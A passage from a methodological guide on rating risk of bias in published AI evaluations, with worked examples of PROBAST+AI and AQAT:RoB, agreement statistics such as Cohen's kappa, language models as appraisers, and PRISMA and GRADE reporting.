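Adding test questions solves only the problem in the first row, and with the other problems it makes a wrong score look more certain. If a paper only tests an existing system, a "no" to question 4.2, on sample size, should therefore not lead by itself to a rating of high risk of bias.

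A missing confidence interval is not a bias, and the appraiser can usually calculate one. For a score p on n questions, the approximate interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula fails when a system gets every question right or every question wrong, because the interval then has zero width. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem, and shows how little a few runs can establish. Five failures in five runs show only that the success rate is below 45%, and it takes 29 failures in 29 runs to show that it is below 10%.

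Repeated attempts at the same questions do not replace new questions. Suppose a system scores 80% when researchers ask it 100 questions five times each. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives an interval of about 76% to 84%. If the system gives the same answer every time, the correct interval is still the one for 100 answers, 72% to 88%. Kelly's team allowed for dependence between answers by treating each group of four related questions as one unit when calculating its intervals.

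### Which checks rest on measurements

Researchers have measured how scores change with the model version, the reasoning effort, how refusals are treated and how many attempts must succeed. They have also measured model graders' preference for their own answers, although its cause and size are disputed. Studies of graders' preference for longer answers have produced conflicting results. An appraiser can calculate the effects of keeping the best attempt, dropping failed questions and rebalancing the test set if the paper gives enough detail.

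The checks on unequal tuning, weak baselines, human comparison groups, human graders' expertise and blinding, and late choice of metrics are based on reasoning alone, without empirical evidence. McGregor and colleagues' severity ratings for benchmark failures are expert estimates, so they do not provide that evidence. An appraiser who rates a paper at high risk of bias for one of these faults should explain how the fault probably changed the paper's score.

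## From single answers to an overall rating

After the checks in the previous sections, an appraiser has a dozen or more answers about one reported result. The appraiser uses them to rate each domain and then, with most tools, to give the result a single overall rating.

### From answers to a domain rating

Tools differ in how much of the first step they leave to judgement. Cochrane's current tool for trials leaves the least. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool has algorithms that convert the answers in each domain into a proposed rating. In PROBAST+AI, a "no" or "probably no" only flags a possible problem, and Moons and colleagues state that one "no" does not automatically put the domain at high risk. AQAT:RoB has no signalling answers, so the appraiser bases the rating directly on the facts.

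Where the tool leaves room for judgement, it helps to estimate how far each fault could have moved the score. A rating of low risk may be fair if only 2% of the test questions leaked. Faults that move the score in the same direction add up. If leakage raises a score by two points and dropped questions raise it by three, each may be too small to affect a review's conclusion, but the combined five points could reverse it.

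A "no information" answer also needs judgement. The domain can still be rated low risk if the missing detail could hardly matter, but it is rated unclear if the detail could matter a great deal. A domain with a serious known fault is rated high risk even if other details are missing, because learning them would not remove the fault.

### Rules for combining the domains

In the 2019 version of PROBAST, the overall risk of bias is low only if all four domains are low, high if any domain is high, and unclear if at least one domain is unclear and the others are low (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021, *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*). The reasoning is that strength in one domain cannot repair a fault in another. For example, if an AI system saw the test questions in training, its score may be inflated even if the answer key is perfect.

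This "worst domain decides" rule does not account for small biases that accumulate across domains. A paper could have a slight upward bias in each of four domains and be rated low risk in each, and therefore overall, even though its score is several points too high. Cochrane's tool for trials partly deals with this. According to Huang's team, its overall rating generally follows the worst domain but can be more severe if several domains raise some concerns.

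PROBAST+AI starts from the 2019 rule but lets appraisers depart from it. They can rate the overall risk of bias as low despite a high rating in the analysis domain if the only fault is the lack of an external test and the developers validated the model internally on a large dataset. With that much data a model overfits less, and internal validation measures most of the overfitting that remains, so the score is probably about right for similar patients. Moons and colleagues do not say in their article how large the dataset has to be.

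This exception should stay narrow, because a large dataset does not make up for a faulty answer key or for test questions that leaked into the model's training data.

AQAT:RoB has no rule for the overall rating. Ye leaves the choice to the user because the right threshold may depend on the purpose of the appraisal, but expects that one domain rated high risk would usually make the overall rating high. Two reviews could therefore use the same tool and combine its ratings differently, so reviewers should choose a rule in their protocol, before they know which papers it will favour.

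### One paper, worked through

Suppose reviewers want to know how often chatbots correctly answer patients' questions about their medicines. One included paper comes from a hospital that further trained an existing language model on 30,000 messages between patients and pharmacists. The hospital tested the chatbot on 500 other messages and reports that it "answers patients' questions correctly 90% of the time".

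The form below rewords the five domains of AQAT:RoB as questions to which "yes" points to low risk. It adds an analysis domain with questions on leakage and missing answers, adapted from PROBAST+AI, and one on external testing.

| Domain and rating | Question | Evidence in the paper | Answer | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: low | Did they come from the intended users? | Patients sent all 500 through the hospital's app | Yes | None |
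| Questions: low | Did the researchers select them fairly? | They drew them at random from a year's messages | Yes | None |
| Questions: low | Did the researchers keep the original wording? | They removed only names and dates of birth | Probably yes | Negligible |
| Answer key: unclear | Did qualified people write it from a sound source? | Two pharmacists worked separately from a current guideline, and a third settled disagreements | Yes | None |
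| Answer key: unclear | Did it allow for every valid answer? | The paper does not say | No information | Too low, if graders rejected valid answers |
| System's answers: low | Did the researchers grade a typical answer? | The chatbot gave one answer to each question | Yes | None |
| Graders: low | Did they have the right expertise? | Pharmacists graded accuracy | Yes | None |
| Graders: low | Were they unaware of who wrote the answers? | They knew, but blinded colleagues who regraded 100 answers changed only one verdict | No | About one point, in either direction |
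| Outcomes: low | Does the metric match the claim? | It is the share of answers that were correct | Yes | None |
| Outcomes: low | Did the researchers choose it in advance? | A dated protocol names it | Yes | None |
| Analysis: high | Did the researchers avoid leakage? | The training messages came from other patients, and the test messages were never public | Yes | None |
| Analysis: high | Did they handle unanswered questions properly? | They left out 40 questions that the chatbot declined to answer | No | Too high, by about seven points |
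| Analysis: high | Did they test the chatbot elsewhere? | All the messages came from one hospital | No | Probably too high for other hospitals |

The graders domain is rated low risk despite a "no", because the blinded check indicates that knowing the source made little difference. The analysis domain is rated high risk mainly because the score leaves out the unanswered questions. The chatbot got 414 of the 460 graded questions right, or 90%, but only 82.8% of all 500. The answer key might have lowered the score, but by an unknown amount, so the appraiser should not assume that the two effects cancel out.

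The reviewers can correct the main fault themselves by using 82.8%. If they also write to the hospital and learn that graders accepted any answer consistent with the guideline, the answer key is now at low risk of bias. The missing external test is then the only remaining reason to rate the analysis at high risk, and the rules give different results.

| Rule | 90%, as published | 82.8%, after the hospital's reply |
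|---|---|---|
| Worst domain decides | High | High |
| PROBAST+AI's exception | High, because dropping questions is a separate fault | Low, if the reviewers consider 30,000 messages a large dataset |
| AQAT:RoB alone | User decides: eight subdomains low, one unclear | User decides: all nine subdomains low |
| Adding up points | 9 out of 13 | 11 out of 13 |

The published score does fairly well on AQAT:RoB alone because the tool has no rated question about missing answers. For the corrected score, a rating of low risk of bias seems better, because the 82.8% is probably accurate for this hospital. The reviewers can record their doubts about other hospitals under applicability.

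The last row illustrates the earlier objection to summed scores, that minor strengths can offset a fatal flaw. A paper whose system had been trained on every test question, but which did everything else well, would get 12 points out of 13. It would rank above the hospital's paper even though the system's test score was worthless. Giving leakage more points would not solve this, because the right weight depends on how much leaked in each paper, from 1% of the questions, which hardly matters, to all of them, which is fatal. A sum also hides the direction of each bias.

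### Double rating and Cohen's kappa

*Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (2023) distinguishes between disagreements where one appraiser missed a fact and disagreements where the appraisers interpreted the same fact differently. Pointing to the right sentence in the paper settles the first kind. For the second, the appraisers need a written rule that both can apply to the remaining papers, such as "high if the researchers dropped more than 5% of the questions".

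Reviewers measure agreement on the ratings that people gave before discussing them. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the previous section used for people and models that grade answers:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of papers on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each rating. Suppose two raters assess 100 papers.

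| | Second appraiser: high | Second appraiser: low |
|---|---|---|
| First appraiser: high | 88 | 5 |
| First appraiser: low | 5 | 2 |

Two raters agree on 90 of 100 papers, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each rates 93 papers high risk and 7 low, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. If they had instead agreed on 45 high papers and 45 low ones, and disagreed on the other ten with each rating five of them high, p_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Agreement is 90% in both cases, but kappa is much lower in the first because nearly all the papers are rated high, so two people who hardly read them could agree almost as often.

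Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but uses an estimate of chance agreement that lopsided ratings do not inflate. For two ratings, its p_e is twice the share of high ratings times the share of low ones. In the first example that is 2 × 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.13, which gives an AC1 of 0.89, compared with a kappa of 0.23 for the same 100 papers. Reviewers should publish the full table of ratings, or at least the raw agreement along with either measure.

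### How well appraisers agree

Studies of the original PROBAST have often found low agreement. Venema's team had two reviewers independently rate 102 models that predict cardiovascular disease or its outcomes. They agreed on 90% of the overall ratings, but kappa was only 0.33, largely because almost every model was rated at high risk of bias. On individual questions, agreement ranged from 49% to 97%. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which drew on 139 reviews, reports kappas of 0.04 to 0.26 for the domains and −0.14 to 0.49 for the signalling questions. A negative kappa means raters agreed less often than chance would predict.

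The melanoma experiment tested whether training improves agreement. Six raters who had never used PROBAST assessed 20 studies of models that predict who will develop melanoma, using only the published guidance. They then discussed every question and their disagreements, wrote a manual with rules specific to melanoma studies, and assessed 22 more studies. AC1 for the overall rating rose from 0.07 to about 0.48. Before training, AC1 for individual pairs of raters ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a review's apparent reliability could depend heavily on which two people did the rating.

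Agreement improved most for the overall rating, the outcome domain and the analysis domain, and hardly at all for participants and predictors. The same people rated both sets of studies, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Better agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings became more accurate, because another team could write different rules, agree just as well and reach different conclusions.

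These figures are for the 2019 version of PROBAST. PROBAST+AI has different questions in the outcome and analysis domains and rates development separately, so its reliability could be better or worse.

In the pilot of AQAT:RoB, two of the four physicians rated each study, without special training. The pairs agreed on 86.1% of the ratings, with a kappa of 0.70. Across nine subdomains and 16 studies, that means they disagreed on 20 of 144 ratings. Agreement was highest for how researchers selected the questions (kappa 0.86) and lowest for how they selected the model's answers (kappa 0.30).

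The pilot is encouraging but small. The 68.8% agreement on answer selection means agreement on 11 of 16 studies, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 86%. Two of the four physicians had also served on the panel that helped develop the tool. The figures before peer review were 82.8% and 0.63. They rose because Ye's team removed two domains; nobody rated the studies again. The 0.70 covers all the subdomains together, so it is not comparable with the 0.33 that Venema and colleagues found for overall ratings.

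### Whether the ratings predict anything

Even if appraisers agree perfectly, their ratings may not reflect bias. One way to check is to see whether results rated at high risk of bias hold up worse on new data. Venema and colleagues did this with a registry of cardiovascular prediction models published from 1990 to early 2015. They found 556 models that had been tested on external data at least once.

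Rating all of these with the full tool would have taken too long, so the team made a short form of six PROBAST questions. One question covered how researchers assessed the outcome, and the other five covered the analysis, including sample size, missing data and correction for overfitting. Each fault scored one point, and a total of one or more meant a rating of high risk of bias.

The team then compared each model's original performance with its performance in the external tests. The measure was the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so they calculated the change as a share of the performance above 0.5:

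change = (new AUC − original AUC) / (original AUC − 0.5)

A model that falls from 0.70 to 0.60 has lost half of its ability to tell patients apart.

| Rating | External tests with both AUCs | Median change | Middle half of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,113 | −11.7% | −33.3% to +2.6% |
| Low | 28 | −0.9% | −6.2% to +4.2% |

For a model with an original AUC of 0.80, the median changes correspond to a new AUC of about 0.765 if the model was rated at high risk of bias and 0.797 if it was rated at low risk. Models may do worse on new data simply because the patients differ. After the team adjusted for this and other features of the studies, the gap between the groups was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6).

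The ratings were therefore somewhat informative about groups of models, but much less so about any single model. In a quarter of the tests of high-risk models, performance improved by at least 2.6%. The low-risk group had only 28 tests, so its median is uncertain. The study examined only how well models ranked patients, because too few papers reported calibration in a usable form.

Venema and colleagues rated the studies in which researchers had built the models. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI would now assess those studies mainly for quality of development. The results therefore give weaker support to the part of the tool that covers tests of existing systems, which is the part needed for most AI evaluations.

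Researchers could run an equivalent test for AI benchmarks by taking papers that appraisers had already rated, testing the same systems on new questions of the same kind, and comparing how far the scores fell. They would have to act quickly, because companies often withdraw old versions of their models. The evidence in earlier sections is about single faults, such as the leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected in studies of civil war. That evidence supports asking about leakage, but it does not show that scores in papers with an overall rating of "high" are the most likely to fall.

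### When nearly every paper is at high risk

Venema's team rated 98 of the first 102 models at high risk of bias with the full tool, and 527 of all 556 with the short form. Critics object that such a tool cannot tell papers apart. If 95% of papers are rated high, a reader learns almost nothing from a particular paper's high rating. The metareview of 139 reviews describes this as a ceiling effect and suggests it may have hidden changes in research quality over time.

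The combining rule is partly responsible. If each of four domains had an independent 40% chance of being rated high, 87% of papers would be rated high overall. With six domains, 95% would be. A tool with more domains will tend to rate more papers high, even if the papers are no worse. In Venema's sample, however, the analysis domain caused most of the high ratings and the other three added little.

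One reply is that the research may really be that weak. The few models rated low risk held up better on new data, which gives this view some support. A strict tool can still help readers find the few papers that deserve the most trust.

Venema and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They note that the number of faults varied a lot among the high-risk models and that models with fewer faults generally lost less performance, and they suggest exploring an intermediate category. Their finding also complicates the case against summed scores, because the number of faults is a sum. But they chose the six questions for their likely effect on performance, and the count predicted results across hundreds of models, so adding up all the answers on a form would not necessarily rank two particular papers correctly.

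Appraisers can reduce the problem without changing the tool by reserving "high" for faults big enough to matter and writing the direction and probable size of the bias next to each rating, as in the worked example. Readers can then distinguish between two papers rated "high" when one score is inflated by about seven points and the other comes from a system trained on the test questions.

If reviewers need only the overall rating, the ceiling effect can at least save them time. The full PROBAST took Venema's reviewers up to an hour per model and the short form about 15 minutes. The team used the full tool only on the 29 models that the short form had rated low or unclear, and just one of them changed to high. With this shortcut, however, readers do not learn what else was wrong with the other papers.

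### Language models as appraisers

Because appraisal is slow, researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time performed much worse than experts. Tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results.

In *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025), four models answered the tool's 11 signalling questions about each of ten studies. On average, 73% of their answers were correct, counting an answer as correct only if its reasons were sound. The mistakes included reversing who was blinded to what and treating a test as accurate because doctors use it often. Some models also answered that cut-offs had been chosen in advance when the researchers had calculated them from the data.

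Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, compared four models' answers with expert ratings of 245 trials in children. The best model scored 0.71 on micro-F1, a measure of correct classification on which 1 is perfect. The models often answered "no information" when the paper contained the evidence. But expert ratings are an imperfect standard. When two people separately rated 20 papers, their answers agreed with a kappa of 0.40, even though both could see a model's suggestions.

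Huang and colleagues tested whether ten newer models follow the rules of Cochrane's tool for trials. All ten applied the worst-domain rule correctly at least 94% of the time. They did much worse at the earlier step of turning signalling answers into domain ratings. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave domain ratings that were consistent with its own answers 88% of the time. Because each assessment has five domains, these errors add up, and only 45% of the model's assessments were consistent from the first answer to the overall rating. This figure does not measure whether experts would agree with the ratings.

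That weakness is easy to avoid when a tool has fixed rules, because ordinary software can calculate the ratings from the model's answers. Huang's team found that enforcing the rules improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. PROBAST+AI and AQAT:RoB have no such rules for rating their domains, so a person has to rate them.

Models also misjudge evidence that they have found. In a separate test based on Cochrane's older tool, when models picked out nearly the same passage as the experts, they still gave the wrong rating in 19% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. A reviewer who uses a model as an assistant should therefore check both that each passage is in the paper and that the model interpreted it correctly. Reviewers would also be wise not to use a model to appraise papers that test it or a closely related model, since models used as graders tend to favour their own answers.

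## Reporting the judgements in a review

Readers can check a rating of "high" or "low" only if the review explains how the reviewers reached it. In medicine, the usual standard is PRISMA 2020, a guideline on what systematic reviews should report. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* contains a 27-item checklist and replaces the 2009 version. A companion article, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, explains each item in detail. The following items bear on risk of bias in the included studies.

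| Item | What reviewers should report |
|---|---|
| 11 | The tool and its version, its domains, any changes to it, the rule for the overall rating, how many people rated each study, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements |
| 13c | How they arranged the studies in tables and graphs |
| 13e and 13f | Any analysis that compares studies by rating or leaves some out, and whether they planned it in advance |
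| 15 | How they judged certainty in the evidence as a whole |
| 18 | A rating for every study in every domain, an overall rating, and a justification for each |

None of this depends on medicine, so reviewers of other AI evaluations can follow the same items.

### Describing the tool and the raters

A review needs to report more than the name of its tool, as the inconsistent use of QUADAS-AI shows. Ghimire, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, rated 1,063 studies with PROBAST and added some considerations from its AI version. They mention 21 signalling questions, one more than PROBAST has, but do not identify the extra question or say how many people rated each study.

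Breen, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Ovarian Cancer Histopathology*, give a fuller account. They reviewed 45 papers on AI programs that analyse microscope images of tissue from patients with ovarian cancer. Three people, including at least one computer scientist and one clinician, rated each model with PROBAST. The team explains that it left out the applicability ratings because the papers addressed such different questions. It also gives a rough rule for sample size, under which fewer than 100 samples would probably count as high risk and more than 1,000 as low. A reader who disagrees with that rule can work out which ratings it might have affected.

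PRISMA's item 18 calls for a justification of each rating, such as a quotation from the paper. The simplest way to do this is to publish the completed forms, with the answer to every signalling question and the evidence behind it. Long forms can go in a public repository. If reviewers used a language model to help with the ratings, item 11 also covers how they used it and how well it performed.

### Tables, traffic-light plots and bar charts

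A table by study has a row for each paper and a column for each domain, with room for short reasons. A traffic-light plot has the same layout, with coloured circles instead of words, typically green for low risk and red for high. It is quicker to scan but has no room for reasons. A stacked bar chart has one bar for each domain, divided by the share of papers with each rating, and does not identify individual papers.

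Breen and colleagues published both a bar chart and a table by study. The chart summarises these totals:

| | High | Unclear | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 36 | 3 |
| Predictors | 11 | 25 | 9 |
| Outcome | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Analysis | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 37 | 8 | 0 |

All 37 papers with a high overall rating were high in the analysis domain. Readers cannot tell from the totals how many were high only there. The number could be anywhere from 7, if the high ratings in the other three domains (6, 11 and 13 papers) did not overlap, to 24, if they overlapped as much as possible. The table by study shows that it was 19, and that four papers were high in all four domains.

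The eight papers with an unclear overall rating also differ, although they look the same in the bar chart. Four were unclear in every domain, so a reader knows almost nothing about their risk of bias. Another three were low risk in two domains and unclear in the other two, and a reply from their authors might settle the overall rating.

*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* calls summary counts alone inadequate for this reason. A statement such as Kell's, that 85% of systems were at high risk, helps describe a field, but readers also need to know which papers have which faults. A bar chart therefore works best as a supplement to the table.

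The table in the ovarian cancer review lists judgements by study but gives no reasons, so a reader can see that a paper was rated at high risk of bias for predictors but not why. A column for reasons could also give the likely direction and size of each bias.

Sorting the studies in the table from low to high risk of bias puts the most trustworthy results first. If the review includes a forest plot, which shows each study's result with its confidence interval, reviewers can print the ratings beside the results. If reviewers rate several results from one paper, the table needs a separate overall rating column for each result. PRISMA gives an example from a review of 24 studies, where the table has separate overall columns for which products people selected and how much they consumed.

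### Leaving studies out

Ratings should also affect what the review concludes. The most drastic option is to exclude studies. Gupta, Wood and colleagues (2024) asked in *Quantum Machine Learning for Digital Health?* whether machine learning on quantum computers could outperform ordinary methods on health data. They excluded 123 of the 169 eligible studies for insufficient rigour.

At least two reviewers scored each study on the team's own criteria. These included whether the researchers had justified their choice of algorithm and whether they had examined how data encoding affected the algorithm's performance. The team published the distribution of scores, so readers can see how common each weakness was. However, the criteria do not measure risk of bias. One of them gave more points for larger inputs, but input size relates more to how realistic a test was than to whether its result was accurate.

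Excluding a study is easier to defend when a specific fault makes its result unusable. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, left one brain-scan study out of their meta-analysis because the program's output had helped determine the answer key. Excluding every paper rated at high risk of bias may achieve little. In the ovarian cancer review, it would have removed 37 papers and left eight whose risk was unclear.

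If the paper gives enough detail, reviewers can correct the result instead, as with the hospital chatbot's unanswered questions in the previous section.

### Analysing low-risk studies separately

Reviewers can keep every study but check whether those at low risk of bias have a different pooled result. Suppose the pooled accuracy is 84% across 24 chatbot results but 76% across the six at low risk of bias. The review should lead with 76% and report 84% as a comparison.

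This check requires some low-risk studies, but the neurosurgery review had none. Ghimire and colleagues rated 962 studies at high risk of bias and 101 at unclear risk. The pooled AUC, the measure Venema's team also used, was 0.86 across the 451 studies that reported one, and also 0.86 in the 71 of these that were not at high risk. They concluded that the weakest studies did not explain the high AUC.

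The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because all 71 studies in the supposedly better group were rated unclear. They may have had the same faults and reported them less fully. Also, a common reason for the high ratings was failure to check calibration, which makes a study less informative but does not change its AUC.

A second comparison used the 241 studies with external or temporal validation, and the pooled AUC was again 0.86. This comparison is more informative because it excludes studies with a specific weakness. But the team took one AUC from each study and did not report in the article whether it came from the external test or from the data used to build the model. If many came from the data used to build the model, the pooled AUC would be weak evidence of performance on new patients.

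### Lowering certainty under GRADE

Reviewers use GRADE to rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They consider risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (how far the studies depart from the review's question), imprecision and publication bias. Concerns about applicability belong under indirectness, so a gap between the test and the question should not lower certainty again under risk of bias.

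Reviewers can carry out every step and still fail to reflect their risk-of-bias ratings in the certainty they report. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, rated 22 of 29 studies at high or unclear overall risk of bias. Yet their GRADE table lists "no serious" risk of bias for all seven analyses and high certainty for six.

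This is partly because their rule was to lower certainty if at least a third of the studies were rated at high risk of bias in any domain. Unclear ratings did not count, so a review could still report high certainty even if every study was rated unclear in every domain.

They also seem to have misapplied the rule in their analysis of five studies of lupus nephritis, a kidney complication of the disease. According to the article's citations, two of the five (40%) had a high rating for the reference standard, which is above the threshold of a third. The certainty for this analysis was already low because of inconsistency and imprecision, so a further reduction would have made it very low. A reader can find this error only because the article identifies the studies behind each rating.

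Wang's team planned to compare the low-risk studies with the rest, but neither the article's text nor its table of pooled results includes that comparison. They reported that removing studies at high overall risk made no significant difference, but, as in the neurosurgery review, this kept the studies whose risk was unclear.

A better rule would be to lower certainty for risk of bias unless the low-risk studies alone support much the same conclusion. Reviewers should set the rule in their protocol and apply it to each analysis separately. Outside medicine, they could use the same five headings, although GRADE was developed for studies of treatments. Wang and colleagues note that GRADE may miss some sources of uncertainty in diagnostic research.

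### Wording the conclusion

The lupus review warns in its conclusion of pervasive methodological weaknesses and says the models are not ready for routine use. Its GRADE table is less cautious, so someone who reads only the table would get a different message.

The ovarian cancer review is more consistent. Breen and colleagues did not pool the results because the models and outcomes varied too much, and they concluded that no model had been shown to be ready for real-world use. That conclusion follows from the ratings and does not imply that the models are inaccurate.

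Some reviewers use standard phrases, such as "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty. PRISMA's item 15 calls for reviewers to define any such phrases, since readers may otherwise mistake them for stylistic choices.

Cautious wording does not make up for missing evidence. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined how researchers describe language models that do parts of a systematic review, such as screening articles or extracting data. They searched nine databases up to 1 December 2025 and included 229 studies, which tested models on 440 tasks against a reference standard. They assessed reporting with an adapted Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool and methods with an adapted QUADAS-2, and counted the claims and caveats.

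| What they assessed | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness of reporting, from 0 to 1 | 0.52 on average; 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for the protocol |
| Risk of bias | Low in 60.6% of assessments |
| Researchers fixed the test set before they tuned the prompt | Not reported for 99.8% of tasks |
| Claims and caveats | 837 claims, of which 33.2% were strong, and 693 caveats |
| Claim that the model outperformed a comparator | Made for 64.8% of tasks |
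| Claim that the model was ready for practical use | Made for 47.5% of tasks, and qualified in 93.3% of cases |

Most of the researchers chose their words carefully, but readers cannot tell from a phrase such as "may be ready for use" that the team may have tuned its prompt on the test questions. A reviewer summarising these papers should name the missing safeguard in the conclusion.

Quoting only the share of low ratings can mislead readers. Almost none of this research reported a basic precaution against leakage, yet a reader who saw only the 60.6% could conclude that most of it was sound. PROBAST+AI would not allow a "yes" to its leakage question without evidence, but the adapted QUADAS-2 evidently allowed many low ratings despite the missing reports.

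### Collections that need two tools

Reviews of AI often include studies of different types. Das (2026), in *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI*, mapped 278 studies that applied AI to lung CT scans. Of these, 216 used AI to detect or describe existing cancers and other lesions, seven used it to predict future cancer, and 55 had other aims, such as predicting survival. The review used QUADAS-3 for the first group and PROBAST+AI for the other 62 studies.

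| Tool | Studies | Low | High | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-3 | 216 | 88 (41%) | 58 (27%) | 70 (32%) |
| PROBAST+AI | 62 | 25 (40%) | 20 (32%) | 17 (27%) |

Das did not combine the ratings into a numerical score or test for differences between the tools. This was sensible because the same rating can mean different things under different tools. For example, PROBAST+AI would count a failure to check a model's predicted probabilities as a fault, but this would matter much less under QUADAS-3, which concerns diagnostic accuracy. The similar shares of low ratings are therefore no evidence that the two groups of studies were equally sound.

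The review does combine the two tools' ratings in one analysis, which counts how many studies reported all six elements of what Das calls a complete evidence chain, from the patients' context to validation. The chain was complete in 22 of the 113 low-risk studies (19.5%) and 4 of the 78 high-risk ones (5.1%). Because the ratings are combined, a reader cannot tell whether the pattern holds for each tool. Das describes the comparison as purely descriptive, and some association is to be expected because validation affects both the chain and the ratings.

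Reviewers with a mixed collection of studies should publish a separate table for each tool and give the number of studies in each. They should also say which part of PROBAST+AI they used. Das's article gives one overall rating for each of the 62 studies, not separate ratings for development and evaluation.

Comparisons between reviews need the same care. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI rated about 40% of the lung studies at low risk, but reviewers using PROBAST rated none of the 1,063 neurosurgery studies at low risk. The lung studies may have been better, or their raters may have been less strict. Readers would have to compare the completed forms to find out.

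### When no tool fits

Some reviewers skip appraisal because no existing tool suits their papers. This is reasonable if the review does not rely on results that could be biased. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers to decide what information should accompany a published AI evaluation. Twenty gave recommendations, 15 proposed frameworks, eight discussed considerations, seven were position papers and two were regulations.

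According to the review's methods section, standard risk-of-bias tools did not apply to such documents. This is a good reason, because a recommendation to publish the exact prompt, for example, may be helpful or impractical but is not an estimate that can be too high or too low. The main risks lay in how the team chose and interpreted the papers. Two reviewers independently classified each of the 730 extracted recommendations and other points, with kappas of at least 0.865. If the team had relied on an experimental result from one of the papers, it would still have needed to appraise that result.

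The same article describes a database of about 102,000 published test results. Anyone who pooled those scores would need to appraise them, and would often have to answer "no information", because 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

If a review relies on test results and no suitable tool exists, the reviewers have reason to adapt an existing one or write a short list of checks, as Souei and colleagues did for deep brain stimulation. They should publish the adapted tool or list and explain what it leaves out.

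### A paragraph and a table row to copy

The following paragraph describes an imaginary review of how often chatbots correctly answer patients' questions about their medicines. Reviewers can replace the details with their own.

> Two reviewers independently rated each result with AQAT:RoB (2026), after a pilot on three papers, and a third settled disagreements. They added an analysis domain on leakage, unanswered questions and external testing, and a rating for applicability, both based on PROBAST+AI (2025). A result was at high overall risk if any domain was high, unless its only fault was the lack of an external test and the developers had validated the system internally and had at least 10,000 training cases. The remaining results were unclear if any domain was unclear, and otherwise low. The reviewers wrote to authors when a missing detail could have changed a rating. Before discussion,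 the two reviewers agreed on 20 of 24 overall ratings. Six results were at low risk, 13 were at high risk and five were unclear. As planned in the protocol, the main analysis used only the six low-risk results. Their pooled accuracy was 76%, compared with 84% for all 24. The reviewers lowered certainty from high to moderate for indirectness, because most of the six came from a single hospital. Chatbots therefore probably answer about three-quarters of these questions correctly. The completed forms are in a public repository.

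The row below is for the hospital chatbot from the previous section, after the reviewers had corrected its score and received the hospital's reply.

| Result | Questions | Answer key | System's answers | Graders | Outcomes | Analysis | Overall | Applicability | Reasons and likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital chatbot: 82.8% of 500 questions correct | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | Low, under the exception | Unclear | No test at another hospital, where accuracy may be lower. The published 90% left out 40 unanswered questions, which the reviewers counted as wrong. The hospital confirmed that graders accepted any answer consistent with the guideline. |
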